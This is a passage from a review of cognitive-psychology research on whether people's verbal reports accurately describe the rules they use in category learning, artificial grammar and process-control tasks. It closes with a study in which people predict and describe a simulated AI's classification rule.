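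If an analysis tests many rules, one may fit a student's answers by chance, and the student would be wrongly classified as a rule user. To check for this, the team simulated 62 students who sorted by similarity to a typical member of each category. The analysis classified none of them as rule users, though other kinds of integrator might be harder to recognize.

More recent experiments with sounds support the same conclusion. Most learners in *The Effect of Concurrent Auditory Working Memory Task in Auditory Category Learning* (2025) followed rules even when the categories required integrating information, as in *Stable, flexible, common, and distinct behaviors support rule-based and information-integration category learning*.

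All this makes it more believable that people with a diagonal label had used a rule, but it does not prove that they reported the right one. Donkin and colleagues compared models with people's answers rather than their reports, and they caution that some of their rule models may not be easy to put into words.

### Simulated learners with a known rule

Nobody knows which rule a real learner used, so the label can't be checked against it. The simulated learners mentioned earlier avoid this problem because the researchers chose their rules. They come from a longer article by Edmunds, Milton and Wills, also called *Due process in dual process*, which used a method known as model recovery. The full results for a diagonal category follow.

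| Rule that produced the answers | Labeled one feature | Labeled conjunction | Labeled diagonal | Labeled guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Conjunction | 14% | 48% | 38% | 0% |
| Diagonal | 5% | 6% | 83% | 6% |

The method correctly labels most diagonal sorters, but it also labels some conjunction users as diagonal sorters. If a class contained equal numbers of each, about 69% of the diagonal labels would be correct (83 out of 121). If conjunction users were twice as common as diagonal sorters, only 52% would be. A researcher therefore can't judge how far to trust the label without already knowing how common conjunctions are, which the labels were supposed to show.

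The method made the opposite mistake with nearly all the diagonal sorters when the categories were defined by one feature. A steep diagonal can pass through the gap between two such categories and separate them perfectly. It then gives the same answers as a one-feature boundary, and the BIC favors the one-feature boundary because it has fewer adjustable numbers. For the students who learned one-feature categories in the 2016 experiment, "I went by size" may therefore be better evidence of what they did than the fit is.

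Edmunds and her colleagues also tried to reproduce a result that supporters of COVIS had found persuasive. In 2014, Smith and others reported that people could learn a diagonal category if they received feedback after every answer, but not if it came after every sixth. The delay made little difference for a one-feature category. With immediate feedback, 16 of the 21 people learning the diagonal category had diagonal boundaries. In 2017, Edmunds and her colleagues reproduced the accuracy and the labels by simulating only people who followed verbal rules. All 16 simulated learners labelled "diagonal" were using a conjunction, which the original analysis had not included as a candidate.

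The team picked these simulated people by trial and error to match the published pattern, so the simulation shows that rules could have produced that pattern, not that they did. Even so, it weakens the 16 labels as proof that people had learned something they could not describe.

### The case for two systems

Supporters of COVIS base their case on more than fitted boundaries. Ashby (2026), in *Supervisory control of declarative and procedural responding*, stresses that the theory does not assume people have a diagonal line in their heads. The procedural system links stimuli to responses, and researchers use the diagonal only as a diagnostic tool, because it fits the resulting answers better than a one-feature rule does. On this view, it is unsurprising that learners never report a diagonal, and a rule that roughly describes their answers need not be what produced them.

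Ashby's main evidence comes from comparing a one-feature category with the same category rotated to make its boundary diagonal. Humans and monkeys learn the one-feature version faster, while pigeons and rats learn both at the same rate, as they might if they lacked a well-developed system for explicit rules. Delaying feedback by 2.5 seconds impairs learning of the diagonal version, but delays of up to 10 seconds don't affect learning of the one-feature version. A second task that occupies working memory impairs learning of the one-feature version more, even though people learn that version faster. Ashby argues that no theory with a single learning system explains all these results, and that the two tasks differ in more than difficulty.

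Edmunds and colleagues dispute much of this list. They cite a reanalysis in which the effect of the second task disappeared once the researchers excluded people who had not learned, and experiments in which the effect of delayed feedback disappeared after changes to the display or feedback. They also note that a conjunction requires attention to two features, so one-feature and diagonal categories differ in more than how easily people can describe them. The two sides have been responding to each other's experiments for two decades, and reports from a few dozen students will not settle the disagreement.

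They have moved closer on one point, as Ashby now thinks that people are more strongly biased toward rules, and switch systems less often, than existing theories assume. In one diagonal task with heavily overlapping categories, about 70% of participants kept to a one-feature rule through 2,400 trials, though there were only 10 participants. But Ashby still holds that the great majority of people switch to a procedural strategy when the categories barely overlap. In Ashby's example, the diagonal boundary classifies 99.7% of items correctly, and the best one-feature rule 82%. A learner who scores 95% there must be doing more than following a one-feature rule. Ruling out a verbal rule, however, would also require knowing how well the best conjunction or stepped rule does, and the usual comparison leaves those rules out.

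People may also change strategy partway through. *Trial-by-trial identification of categorization strategy* (Hélie, Turner and colleagues, 2017) introduced a version of boundary fitting designed to detect such switches. In simulations with low to moderate noise, it accurately estimated when they happened. A method like this could help test whether a stated rule that doesn't fit a learner's last hundred answers fits the first hundred. If it does, the learner reported a rule they had used earlier and then dropped, rather than one they made up.

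*Asking the right questions* (Kalra, 2025) raises a further difficulty with boundary fitting, which gives each block of answers a single strategy even though both systems might contribute to the same answer. Kalra and colleagues gave people a rule about shapes and then showed them items whose colors also tended to differ between the categories. People took longer to answer when color and shape pointed to different categories. A person in this experiment who said "I went by shape" would be telling the truth but leaving out the influence of color.

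### Checking reports without fitting a boundary

When categories have only a few distinct items, researchers can use the mistakes people make on each item to infer which features they attend to. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Gluck, Staszewski and colleagues, 2001; not the Gluck who studied the card task) used nine simple drawn faces, five in category A and four in category B, that varied in eye height, eye spacing, nose length and mouth height. In two pairs, each with one A face and one B face, the faces differed only in mouth height. Someone who attends only to eye height and nose length cannot tell the faces in each pair apart and should keep making mistakes on them, while someone who attends to other features should have trouble with different faces.

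The team compared such mistakes with what 18 students said aloud while learning and with their later reports. Most had looked for rules about features, and some had also memorized the faces that broke their rule. The paper quotes the final reports of two students and notes that both match what the students had said while learning.

One of the two reports is detailed enough to test, which a statement like "I looked at the nose and the eyes" would not be. The student said that a small nose meant A and a big nose meant B, with two exceptions. A face with a small nose was B if the mouth and the eyes were both low, and a face with a big nose was A if the mouth and the eyes were both high. If small noses are typical of category A, as the students' comments imply, this rule sorts all nine faces correctly. A researcher could give the rule to someone else or turn it into a model, and compare the model's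 answers with the student's face by face.

Edmunds and colleagues recommend building candidate models from people's reports. If two models fit a person's answers about equally well, they would prefer the one that matches the report. This seems reasonable for finding the most likely strategy, but it can't measure how accurate reports are, because the report has already helped choose the strategy it will be compared with. To measure accuracy, a researcher would have to turn the report into a model first and then test how well it predicts answers to new conflict items.

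Little and McDaniel (2014), in *Individual differences in category learning*, ran a simpler test of this kind. They asked learners whether they had tried to memorize the examples or find a rule. The learners also sorted ambiguous items, each of which looked almost the same as a training item but differed in the one attribute that put it in the other category under the rule. Someone who applies the rule therefore sorts these items differently from someone who goes by resemblance to remembered examples.

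The learners' descriptions of themselves predicted both how they sorted these items and how long they took. This was true in two studies, for a rule about how features relate to each other and for a rule about a single feature. The two kinds of learner did not differ in working memory or on a standard test of abstract reasoning. The studies did not fit boundaries, so the agreement does not depend on which models were compared or which penalty was used. But the question was broad, and a learner can know that they looked for a rule and still name the wrong feature, as the learner with the squares did by saying "brightness" after sorting by size.

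## Giving a learner's stated rule to another person

Edmunds and colleagues asked students to write instructions that would let an imagined participant copy their answers. Other researchers have given such instructions to real people. If a stated rule contains what the learner knows, someone who receives only that rule should classify about as well as the learner does. If the recipient does much worse, the learner probably used something the rule left out. The researcher only has to count correct answers, without fitting weights or boundaries to anyone's responses.

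### Letter strings with a hidden grammar

Much of this research uses artificial grammar learning. People study strings of letters such as MTVRX and VXTTVT, which look random but follow hidden rules, and then try to tell strings that follow the rules from strings that break them. The rules form a finite-state grammar, which works like a map with a few numbered points. Each move between points adds a letter. Here is a small one:

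| Point | What may come next |
|---|---|
| Start | M, which leads to point 1 |
| 1 | T, which stays at point 1, or V, which leads to point 2 |
| 2 | The end of the string, or T and then the end, or R, which leads to point 3 |
| 3 | X and then the end |

This grammar allows MTV, MTTVT and MVRX. It doesn't allow MTRV, because R can only follow V. It also doesn't allow MVTT, although one T may follow another at point 1. Someone who has noticed that double T's are common has learned something useful, but will wrongly accept MVTT.

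In a typical experiment, people first memorize strings without knowing that the strings follow rules. They then classify about 65% of the test strings correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The psychologist Arthur Reber, who published experiments with the task from 1967 onwards, claimed that people probably can't consciously access a considerable part of this knowledge.

Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, found the early evidence that people could not tell all they knew to be incomplete. Reber and a colleague had drawn this conclusion without checking how well someone would do by applying the rules people gave. In another study, Reber cited people who correctly rejected a string with only one wrong letter, but afterwards said that this letter was acceptable in that position. They may have rejected the string because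 it broke some other rule they held, so their answers did not necessarily conflict.

### Reasons given during the test

Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984), in *A case of syntactical learning and judgment*, asked people to give a reason with each judgment. Fifty students studied strings from a grammar and then judged new ones, and another 15 served as controls. When students accepted a string, they marked the part that made it right, and when they rejected one, they marked the part that broke the rules. Each mark works as a small rule, so a student who rejects MTRV and marks TR is in effect saying that strings containing TR are wrong.

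The team then calculated the validity of each feature a student had marked, meaning how well it indicated whether a string was grammatical. The average validity of a student's features predicted how many strings that student classified correctly, leaving no significant part of the students' success unexplained. Dulany and colleagues concluded that the students had "correlated grammars", personal sets of conscious rules that were often imperfect and each covered only some strings. Such rules agree with the real grammar often enough to produce scores above chance.

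Reber and two colleagues disputed this in 1985. The students might have judged the strings unconsciously and then guessed at a justification. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1985) replied in *On Consciousness in Syntactic Learning and Judgment*. They simulated students who guessed in this way and found that guessing would produce the observed match between marks and judgments about once in 10 billion attempts.

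The simulations make guessing very unlikely, but a student could have marked TR because it looked wrong, without having had a rule about it beforehand. The mark would then correctly identify what prompted the rejection, but the student might still be unable to mention TR when asked for the rules with no string in view.

Dienes and colleagues tested what people can say without such help. They showed 40 volunteers 20 grammatical strings six times each. Half of the volunteers also saw 20 ungrammatical strings, printed in red. Everyone then classified 50 strings twice and described, as completely as possible, how they had decided and what rules they thought the strings followed. The researchers themselves applied each person's rules to the test strings. If no rule applied to a string, they counted it as half correct, as if the person had guessed. A rule that is always right but covers only a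 tenth of the strings would therefore give a predicted score of 55%.

Finally, the volunteers saw fragments of strings and said which letters could come next.

| | Saw grammatical strings only | Saw both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 65% | 60% |
| Predicted from rules in their own words | 55% | 52% |
| Predicted from answers about the next letter | 63% | 59% |

The rules people put into words accounted for at most a third of their advantage over guessing. People who stated better rules did not classify noticeably better, since the correlation between the scores predicted from their rules and their actual scores was .03. But people's answers about single letters accounted for nearly all of their advantage over guessing.

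These results explain much of the disagreement between Reber and Dulany. As Perruchet, Gallego and Pacteau (1992) note in *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge*, researchers who find the knowledge inaccessible usually ask people to recall it, while their critics ask people to recognize it. The critics also think people know something much simpler than the grammar. With a table of a volunteer's 160 yes-or-no answers, one for each pairing of 32 fragments with five letters, anyone could classify strings about as well as the volunteer. But the researchers had to supply all 160 questions, whereas a person explaining a rule to someone else has to think of what to say.

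### Dictating instructions to a partner

Robert Mathews and colleagues (1989) tested this kind of explanation. Their learners classified strings for 600 trials with feedback, and after every ten trials they gave complete instructions for the task. The researchers transcribed these instructions and passed them on to other people, called "yoked" partners because each relied on a particular learner's instructions. The partners followed the instructions, and their accuracy measured how much the learners had been able to put into words.

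According to Dienes and colleagues, the partners always did substantially worse than the learners. Practice in explaining therefore did not bring the partners up to the learners' level, though these learners had far more practice than the Oxford volunteers, who described their rules only once, at the end. The learners also had feedback, so they could discover that a rule was wrong and correct it in the next set of instructions.

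Partners sometimes do as well as the learners who instruct them. In *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*, Dienes and Fahey cite two studies, one from 1966 and one by Mathews and colleagues from 1988, that used other kinds of task and found that people's instructions accounted for their performance immediately and completely. People can evidently write instructions that work, so the poor results with grammars reflect what people learn from those strings, or how hard it is to describe.

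### Controlling a sugar factory

Stanley, Mathews and colleagues (1989) used the same method to find out when learners become able to explain what they are doing. They studied tasks in which people control a simulated process. In one widely used example, the learner manages a sugar factory and tries to keep output at 9,000 tons by choosing how many workers to employ. Dienes and Fahey give the equation:

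*P*ₙ = 2*W* − *P*ₙ₋₁ + *N*

*P*ₙ is the new output in thousands of tons, *P*ₙ₋₁ is the previous output, *W* is the number of workers in hundreds, and *N* is −1, 0 or 1 at random. If the factory last made 7,000 tons, 800 workers will bring output to 9,000, plus or minus the random part. If the manager keeps the same 800 workers, output falls back to about 7,000. Learners don't know the equation, so the same decision seems to have different effects.

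Stanley's team asked learners for complete instructions after every block of ten trials and gave these to partners. Some learners improved suddenly, but their instructions helped partners only after the learners had done the task well for at least four more blocks.

The delay could mean that learners worked out their rule by watching their own successful decisions, as an observer could have done. It could also mean that they had a rough idea of the rule when they began to improve, but needed time to put it into words a stranger could use.

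Dienes and Fahey suggest that learners might have little to tell another person at first because they remember what worked at each level of output, as if in a look-up table. Twenty volunteers ran the factory for 80 trials and then chose a workforce for each possible level of output, without feedback. They chose correctly for 26% of the levels they had met before and 7% of those they had not. Someone who knew a general rule would have done equally well on both.

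The volunteers also said which levels they remembered seeing. They were no more likely to choose correctly for a level they recognized than expected by chance. Someone who responds well to an output of 7,000 tons but doesn't remember seeing it before would probably not think to mention it in instructions.

A simple rule is to choose a workforce halfway between the current output and the target, so 800 workers for an output of 7,000 tons and a target of 9,000. Because of the random part and the need to hire in whole hundreds, even someone who followed this rule perfectly would come within 1,000 tons of the target on only about 83% of trials. The volunteers did so on 13 of their last 40 trials, or about a third. Their knowledge fell far short of this rule, so a volunteer who stated it would have described a better method than the one they used.

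### Telling learners the best strategy

Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021), in *When instructions don't help*, gave some students the correct rule, rather than a learner's, before training and compared them with students who had to work it out themselves. All 58 sorted patches of stripes for 600 trials with feedback.

In the rule-based version, the instruction was "Respond A if the lines are thick and tilted; otherwise respond B." In the information-integration version, the instruction was to answer A if the lines were "more thick than tilted". The instructed students also saw a short reminder of the rule after every mistake. In the table, students count as using the right type of strategy if their best-fitting boundary was a conjunction in the rule-based version or a diagonal in the information-integration version.

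| | Rule-based, instructed | Rule-based, uninstructed | Integration, instructed | Integration, uninstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 14 | 13 | 15 | 16 |
| Accuracy in the last 50 trials | 82% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Right type of strategy, first 100 trials | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Right type of strategy, last 100 trials | 13 | 3 | 12 | 14 |

The instruction made a large difference in the rule-based version, but the team detected no effect in the integration version. The doubts that Edmunds and colleagues raised could apply to the fitted boundaries, but the accuracy figures don't depend on those boundaries. The pandemic stopped the experiment at a little over half its planned size. With about 15 students in each integration group, the results for that version are compatible with either a moderate benefit or a moderate harm from the instruction.

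COVIS predicts this pattern, since the procedural system learns no rules and so cannot use one. Rosedahl and colleagues also argue that the results are hard to explain if people learn both kinds of category in the same way, for instance by comparing each patch with remembered ones and learning how much attention to give each feature. Each instruction told students to attend to both features, so on that account each should have helped.

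But one of the two sentences was harder to follow than the other. The team remarks that a robot able to measure width and angle could easily be programmed to follow "more thick than tilted", while to a person it feels like comparing two things that can't be directly compared.

The wording was also ambiguous. On the scales the team used, the rule separates the categories only if "tilted" means leaning away from the vertical. The reminder was "Width > Angle is A", and a student who measured the stripes' angle from the horizontal would have compared quantities that hardly distinguish the two categories. The instruction may have failed partly because students could not tell what it meant, which would be a problem for any theory of how they learned.

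### Why a partner fails or succeeds

The sentence about thick and tilted lines was correct but didn't help. So if a learner had truthfully said "I answered A when the lines were more thick than tilted" and a partner had done badly with it, the partner's score would have been a poor measure of the learner's self-knowledge. Even a clear rule can leave out something the partner needs. "Thick and tilted is A" leaves out how thick the lines must be, and the instructed students had to learn the cutoffs from feedback.

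People also apply rules inconsistently. Dienes and colleagues point out that Stanley's team gave people a rule that would control a simulated process almost perfectly, yet those people reached only 60%, so they cannot have applied the rule systematically. The partners of Mathews's learners may have made similar errors. If they did, their scores understate how much the learners told them.

A partner's score can also be too high. If the instructions include examples of strings or parts of strings, the partner may learn from them implicitly, as the learner did, and then succeed partly through knowledge that nobody had put into words.

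Dienes and colleagues avoided both problems by applying the rules themselves. Three judges who scored the same volunteers' rules largely agreed on the results. But the researchers could use only rules that clearly applied to a string, so they had to discard advice such as seeing whether the string sounded like a word, which a human partner could at least have tried. Researchers who write verbal labels for parts of AI models now use a related check, in which they predict from a label when that part will respond.

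Neither method establishes that the learner used the rule. If the learner who sorted squares by size but said "I went by brightness" gave that rule to a partner, the partner would classify every training square correctly. Rosedahl and colleagues describe a more realistic case. Expert radiologists judge the calcium deposits in a mammogram partly by whether they look unusual or vary in shape, which is hard to put into words. A simpler rule recommends further evaluation if a cubic centimeter of tissue contains five or more deposits. A trainee who learned this rule from an expert would do better than chance, even if the expert had not counted deposits in years.

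A partner's total score therefore mainly measures how useful the stated rule is for the task. To learn about the used rule, a researcher has to compare the two people's answers item by item. If a learner and a partner each classify 80% of the items correctly, they may agree on every item or on as few as 60%, depending on how many mistakes they share. The comparison is most informative for conflict items, such as a large light square, on which the learner who sorts by size and the partner who sorts by brightness will disagree.

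A learner and a partner who follows the learner's instructions could agree closely just because most people find the same items difficult. A researcher could check for this by giving a second partner a different learner's instructions. If the first partner shares more of the original learner's mistakes than the second does, the original learner's instructions probably describe something particular to how that learner sorted.

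## When and how people are asked

Dulany's students marked a reason for every string they judged, and Mathews's learners dictated instructions after every ten trials. The people who sorted lines for Edmunds and colleagues described their strategy only once, after 600 trials. These differences in timing may explain some of the disagreement about how well people know their own rules. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed a theory of when to trust a report. They pointed out that psychologists need a theory of how people come up with their answers, just as anyone who weighs things needs at least a rough idea of how a balance works.

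### What people can still remember

In this theory, people can directly report whatever they are paying attention to, because it is in short-term memory. That memory holds only about four familiar items, and new ones soon displace the old. Some items also enter long-term memory, but people may or may not be able to retrieve them later. Anything they never attended to is in neither memory, so if asked about it, they can only infer an answer. For example, someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can report 315, the product of 45 and 7, because they have to hold on to it. The same person can't say how they added 3 and 4, because they recall the answer in one step.

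Practice reduces what people can report. As a task becomes automatic, its steps stop passing through short-term memory, so an expert may be able to report less than a beginner.

The table applies the theory to a learner who sorts squares by size for 300 trials.

| Request | When | What the learner can use to answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Say what you are thinking." | During a trial | Whatever they are attending to |
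| "What were you thinking just then?" | Right after a trial | Recent thoughts, some still in short-term memory |
| "How did you sort the squares?" | After 300 trials | A few remembered trials and general ideas about sorting |
| "Why did you go by size?" | At any time | A reason, if they had one in mind, or else a guess |
| "What if the squares had been striped?" | At any time | Imagination only |

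The learner could answer the third question accurately by recalling a rule they had followed all along. They could also generalize from a few trials, sort some squares in their head and describe what they notice, or say how a sensible person would sort them. In each case, the experimenter hears a sentence about size or brightness and cannot tell how the learner arrived at it. A learner who sorted by resemblance to earlier squares may never have had a rule in mind, in which case asking sooner would not help.

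Ericsson and Simon used the theory to explain many of the failures that Nisbett and Wilson had collected. Like Smith and Miller, they noted that people who saw only one version of a situation had no comparison to remember. In Maier's two-cord experiment, only people who described the solution as arriving in a single step failed to mention the hint.

But this theory, like Nisbett and Wilson's thesis, is hard to prove wrong. Whenever a report is inaccurate, a supporter can say that the person never attended to the information. Ericsson and Simon conceded that the experiments in Nisbett and Wilson's review contained little evidence of what people had attended to. Better tests keep the task the same and change when or how the experimenter asks for the report.

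### A rule on every trial

According to the theory, reports should be most accurate when people state their rule on every trial. Verplanck (1962) described an experiment that seemed to show the opposite. People stated a rule and sorted illustrated cards into two piles, while the experimenters rewarded either correct placements or correct rules. Ericsson and Simon give the results:

| What the experimenters rewarded | Trials with a correct or closely related rule | Trials with a correct placement |
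|---|---|---|
| Placements | 48.4% | 71.8% |
| Rules | 92.8% | 76.8% |

Verplanck concluded that the rules people stated had come apart from their sorting. Dulany, who later studied letter strings, repeated the experiment with O'Connell in 1963 and found two simpler explanations. The first is guessing. With two piles, someone who knows the answer on a share *k* of the trials and guesses on the rest will place this share of the cards correctly:

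*k* + (1 − *k*) / 2

For this to equal 71.8%, *k* must be 43.6%, close to the 48.4% of trials on which people stated a suitable rule.

The second explanation is that the pictures were ambiguous. When Dulany and O'Connell told new people the rules, those people misplaced as many cards as the original participants had.

The two explanations don't fit together perfectly. The second row of the table implies that ambiguous pictures led people with a correct rule to misplace about a fifth of the cards. People stated such a rule on 48.4% of trials, so if they had guessed on the rest, they would have placed only about 64% of the cards correctly. They may have made up the difference with other rules that happened to sort some cards correctly. Dulany and O'Connell's direct check is more convincing. They compared each placement with the rule the person had just stated, and the two disagreed on only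 11 of 34,408 trials. In a similar experiment by Schwartz (1966), people's reasons contradicted their placements on 2 of 1,962 trials.

Someone who announces a rule just before placing a card may follow it because they announced it, which could help explain such close agreement. People who sort in silence might not follow any rule as consistently.

### Reports on one block and on the whole task

In *Individual and age differences in block-by-block dynamics of category learning strategies*, Gouravajhala, Wahlheim and McDaniel (2020) compared earlier and later reports from the same people. Younger and older adults learned categories defined by an either-or rule about how features related to each other. After each block of training, they reported how much they were relying on a rule and how much on remembered examples. They then sorted ambiguous items, which the two strategies should place in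 different categories, as in the studies by Little and McDaniel. Finally, they rated their use of each strategy over all of training. Their reports after the last block predicted this sorting better than their overall ratings did.

Fading memory or the difference between the questions could explain this result. People changed strategies more than earlier research had suggested. Someone who relied on examples for most of the training and found the rule near the end could truthfully give a mixed overall rating but would still sort the ambiguous items by the rule. However, people gave the overall ratings after sorting those items, when they had fresh evidence of their strategy, and the ratings still predicted less.

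Reports given after a task can be accurate if people have no reason to change their rule during it. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment by Frankel, Levine and Karpf (1970), in which people worked on four problems, each with 30 trials without feedback. Afterwards, people described what they had based their answers on, and their descriptions fitted more than 90% of the answers.

Unreliable feedback has the opposite effect. Williams (1977) found that when feedback was consistent, everyone who learned to tell the items apart could also report what the experimenter was rewarding. When feedback was probabilistic, some people learned without being able to report it. Ericsson and Simon suspect that these people had the right rule while they were answering and dropped it when an answer that followed it was marked wrong. In O'Connell (1965), people stated a hypothesis on every trial, and these hypotheses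 accounted for their answers even though the feedback was unreliable. In the weather prediction task, a person who has followed the strong sun card for 150 trials may likewise give up on it after a run of rain and leave it out of a report at the end.

Even immediate reports can be incomplete. In a study by Wilson (1974; not the Wilson who worked with Nisbett), learners wrote down their rule on each trial and then sorted some test items. A week later, they sorted the items again using only the written rule, and so did people who had never seen the task. The learners' second sorting was closer to the strangers' than to their own first sorting, so they had evidently left something out of the written rule and since forgotten it. The omissions were small, since all the sortings were similar and the rules averaged only about eight words. Wilson found larger discrepancies for rules that people wrote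 midway through learning than for rules they wrote at the beginning or end, and thought that people's hypotheses were most complicated in the middle.

### An interview that helps people remember

An interviewer might improve late reports by helping people remember. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tried this with thirty students using the choice-blindness procedure, in which the experimenter secretly swaps the face a person chose for the one they rejected and asks them to explain their choice. After most swaps, the experimenter showed the student the wrong face within seconds and asked why they had chosen it. After one swap, the experimenter laid the picture face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes before letting them turn it over.

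The interviewer asked the student to go back to the moment of choice, hear the question again and see the two faces. The interviewer then asked about each step, such as which part of a face the student had looked at first, but never asked why the student had chosen a face, because the team believed that asking why leads people to justify a choice instead of describing it.

| | Ordinary question | Guided interview |
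|---|---|---|
| Swapped choices | 48 | 25 |
| Noticed on seeing the picture | 5 | 8 |
| Identified only later | 11 | 12 |
| Never identified | 32 | 5 |

Students detected 80% of the swaps after a guided interview and 33% after the ordinary question. The team concluded that people can access their decision processes with help.

But the interview itself may have produced the higher rate, which the team attributes to the repeated requests to recall the pictures. A student who keeps picturing a face for half an hour should notice a different one, even if they invented their whole account of how they chose it. The students who missed the swap after an interview had all chosen by the feeling a face gave them, not by its features, which also suggests that detection depended on visual memory. The team plausibly argues that students who remembered the face so well probably remembered their decision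 too, but they did not test this in the experiment.

The long interview may also have made students more willing to speak up. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found that many people notice a swap but say nothing. A computer showed 41 people pairs of photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. People mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time but later picked out 84% from a sheet showing all the pairs. Their pupils also widened more at swapped pictures than at pictures they had chosen, even on trials where they said nothing.

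Ten people never mentioned a swap, although they later identified 6.7 of the eight swaps on average. Nine of the ten said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. If they knew it was the wrong picture, those reasons were not confabulations, because people who confabulate believe what they say.

People's willingness to report a swap also depends on what they think of the experimenter. In the three experiments in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, people reported more mismatches when the experimenters seemed less reliable. But reluctance probably doesn't explain the whole difference in the study by Petitmengin and colleagues. When the researchers revealed the trick at the end and asked the students which faces had been swapped, the students still failed to identify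 two-thirds of the swaps that had come with the ordinary question.

### Whether asking changes the rule

A measurement is reactive if it changes what it measures. In Ericsson and Simon's theory, whether verbal reports are reactive depends on what people are asked to say. Speaking thoughts that are already in words should change nothing, and putting images into words should only slow people down. Explaining or justifying thoughts requires extra thinking, which can change how a person does the task.

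Karpf (1973) tested thinking aloud on a task much like category learning. People saw pairs of letters that differed in features such as size and color, and had to discover which feature determined the right answer. The 40 people who thought aloud solved as many problems as the 20 who worked silently, but took about 50% longer.

The same pattern holds more widely. In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (a correlation of −.03), whereas describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it. *Tell Us What You Really Think* also reports that thinking aloud did not disrupt performance on a test of whether people reflect before answering. Recognizing faces and solving puzzles that require insight may be exceptions, since some researchers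 have found that talking hinders people at these tasks.

Asking for a rule is closer to asking for an explanation, and studies of how this affects category learning have had mixed results. Bower and King (1967) had people state a hypothesis before each classification, which improved their performance on the first problem but not on later ones. Brehmer (1974) had people explain their rule after every prediction, in enough detail for someone else to use it, and found no effect. Hendrix (1947) found that people who described a principle after learning it were worse at applying it to new cases. Phelan (1965) later confirmed this, and noticed that people describing pictures tended to name features that didn't define the category.

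Most of these studies compared scores, but people can get equal scores with different rules, as with the squares. Baranowski came closer to measuring the rule itself. Psychologists judged the same kind of case on two occasions, and some had to explain their judgments the second time. An equation fitted this group's judgments as well as it fitted the silent group's, but the weights from their first judgments predicted their later ones less well. Explaining their judgments apparently changed how much each feature counted. They also took two or three times as long.

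### Ways of asking for a rule

To learn the rule behind a set of answers, an experimenter should ask right after that set, as Gouravajhala and colleagues did, and before giving feedback that might lead people to drop the rule. Ericsson and Simon also advise asking before people hear that the experiment is over, while the last trials are still in short-term memory.

The first question should be open, because a learner who is asked "Did you use size?" can say yes without remembering anything. "I went by size" is better evidence if nobody has mentioned size. Open questions may miss things, however, so specific questions should follow. In one comparison that Ericsson and Simon cite, a detailed questionnaire at the end brought out information that people had left out of the notes they wrote while learning.

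People also need to be free to say that they have no rule, because they may give a wrong one if pressed. Brehmer accepted answers such as "I guessed". In a study by Rommetveit and Kvale (1965), children played a wheel of fortune on which patterns signaled a win or a loss. One boy had predicted the outcomes correctly but said he didn't know how the patterns differed. When the experimenters pressed him, he gave a description that contradicted the patterns.

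Questions about single moments leave less room for theorizing than questions about the whole task. Hurlburt had people describe, but not explain, what was in their mind when a beeper sounded. In *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, Hurlburt (1990) argues that even thinking aloud captures too little, because people sometimes took 30 minutes to describe one second of experience. In a category-learning experiment, the researcher could interrupt a few random trials and let participants work silently on the rest.

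Long interviews also need a safeguard against hints from the interviewer. Petitmengin's interviewer knew which faces had been swapped and could have given this away unintentionally, although the team found no hints about the faces in the transcripts. Olivares, Vargas and colleagues (2015), in *Neurophenomenology revisited*, propose using interviewers who have not seen what the participant saw.

To find out whether the questions changed the rule, the experimenter needs to compare the questioned group with one that learns in silence, like Karpf's, by giving both the same conflict items at the end. If the people who had to state a rule sort more of these items by an easily named feature, the questions probably influenced which rule they used.

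## People asked to state an AI's rule after learning to predict it

Researchers who test whether people understand an AI system usually ask for predictions, not for a rule. In forward simulation, a person sees a new case and predicts what the AI will output. In counterfactual simulation, the person changes a feature of the case so that the AI will output something else. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) repeats the common assumption that these tests show whether people have formed an accurate mental model of how the AI decides. Baer and colleagues collected both predictions and descriptions, which provide evidence on this assumption.

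### Curves with a highlighted stretch

The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, looked at wavy lines and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each one A or B. A computer program drew each line by adding either a peak or a valley to a random walk, which wanders up and down by chance. The line was an A if the program had added a peak and a B if it had added a valley. The added part took up 15% of the line and could be anywhere along it. The random walk had its own peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not easily pick out the added one by eye.

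Colored highlighting showed which stretch of the line the AI had supposedly based its decision on. It marked where the bump was but not which way it pointed, so people still had to work out what mattered about that stretch. Each person made 20 predictions with feedback, then 20 test predictions without it. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

The highlighting was fully correct for only about a quarter of the people. For the others, the researchers shifted it to overlap with 85%, 70% or 55% of the bump. Two coders counted a description as correct if it named local peaks or troughs and as wrong if it named something else, such as the overall trend. They put descriptions that reported no pattern or mentioned only the coloring in a third category. The coders agreed on 173 of the 200 descriptions before discussing the rest.

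| Overlap with the bump | People | Average test accuracy | Correct description | Wrong description | No pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 | 33 | 13 |

In the last two groups, nobody scored above 75%, where guessing would get 50%, and hardly anyone described the pattern correctly. Some of the highlighting these people saw had nothing to do with the AI's rule, so they could describe it accurately and still be marked wrong. But even with fully correct highlighting, only 14 of 51 people stated the rule, and many predicted no better than chance.

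### Good predictions with a wrong description

In the group with fully correct highlighting, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 test cases correctly. Baer and colleagues give enough figures to work out how their descriptions compared with everyone else's:

| Test score | Correct description | Wrong description | No pattern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or more | 12 | 9 | 2 | 23 |
| 15 or fewer | 2 | 22 | 4 | 28 |

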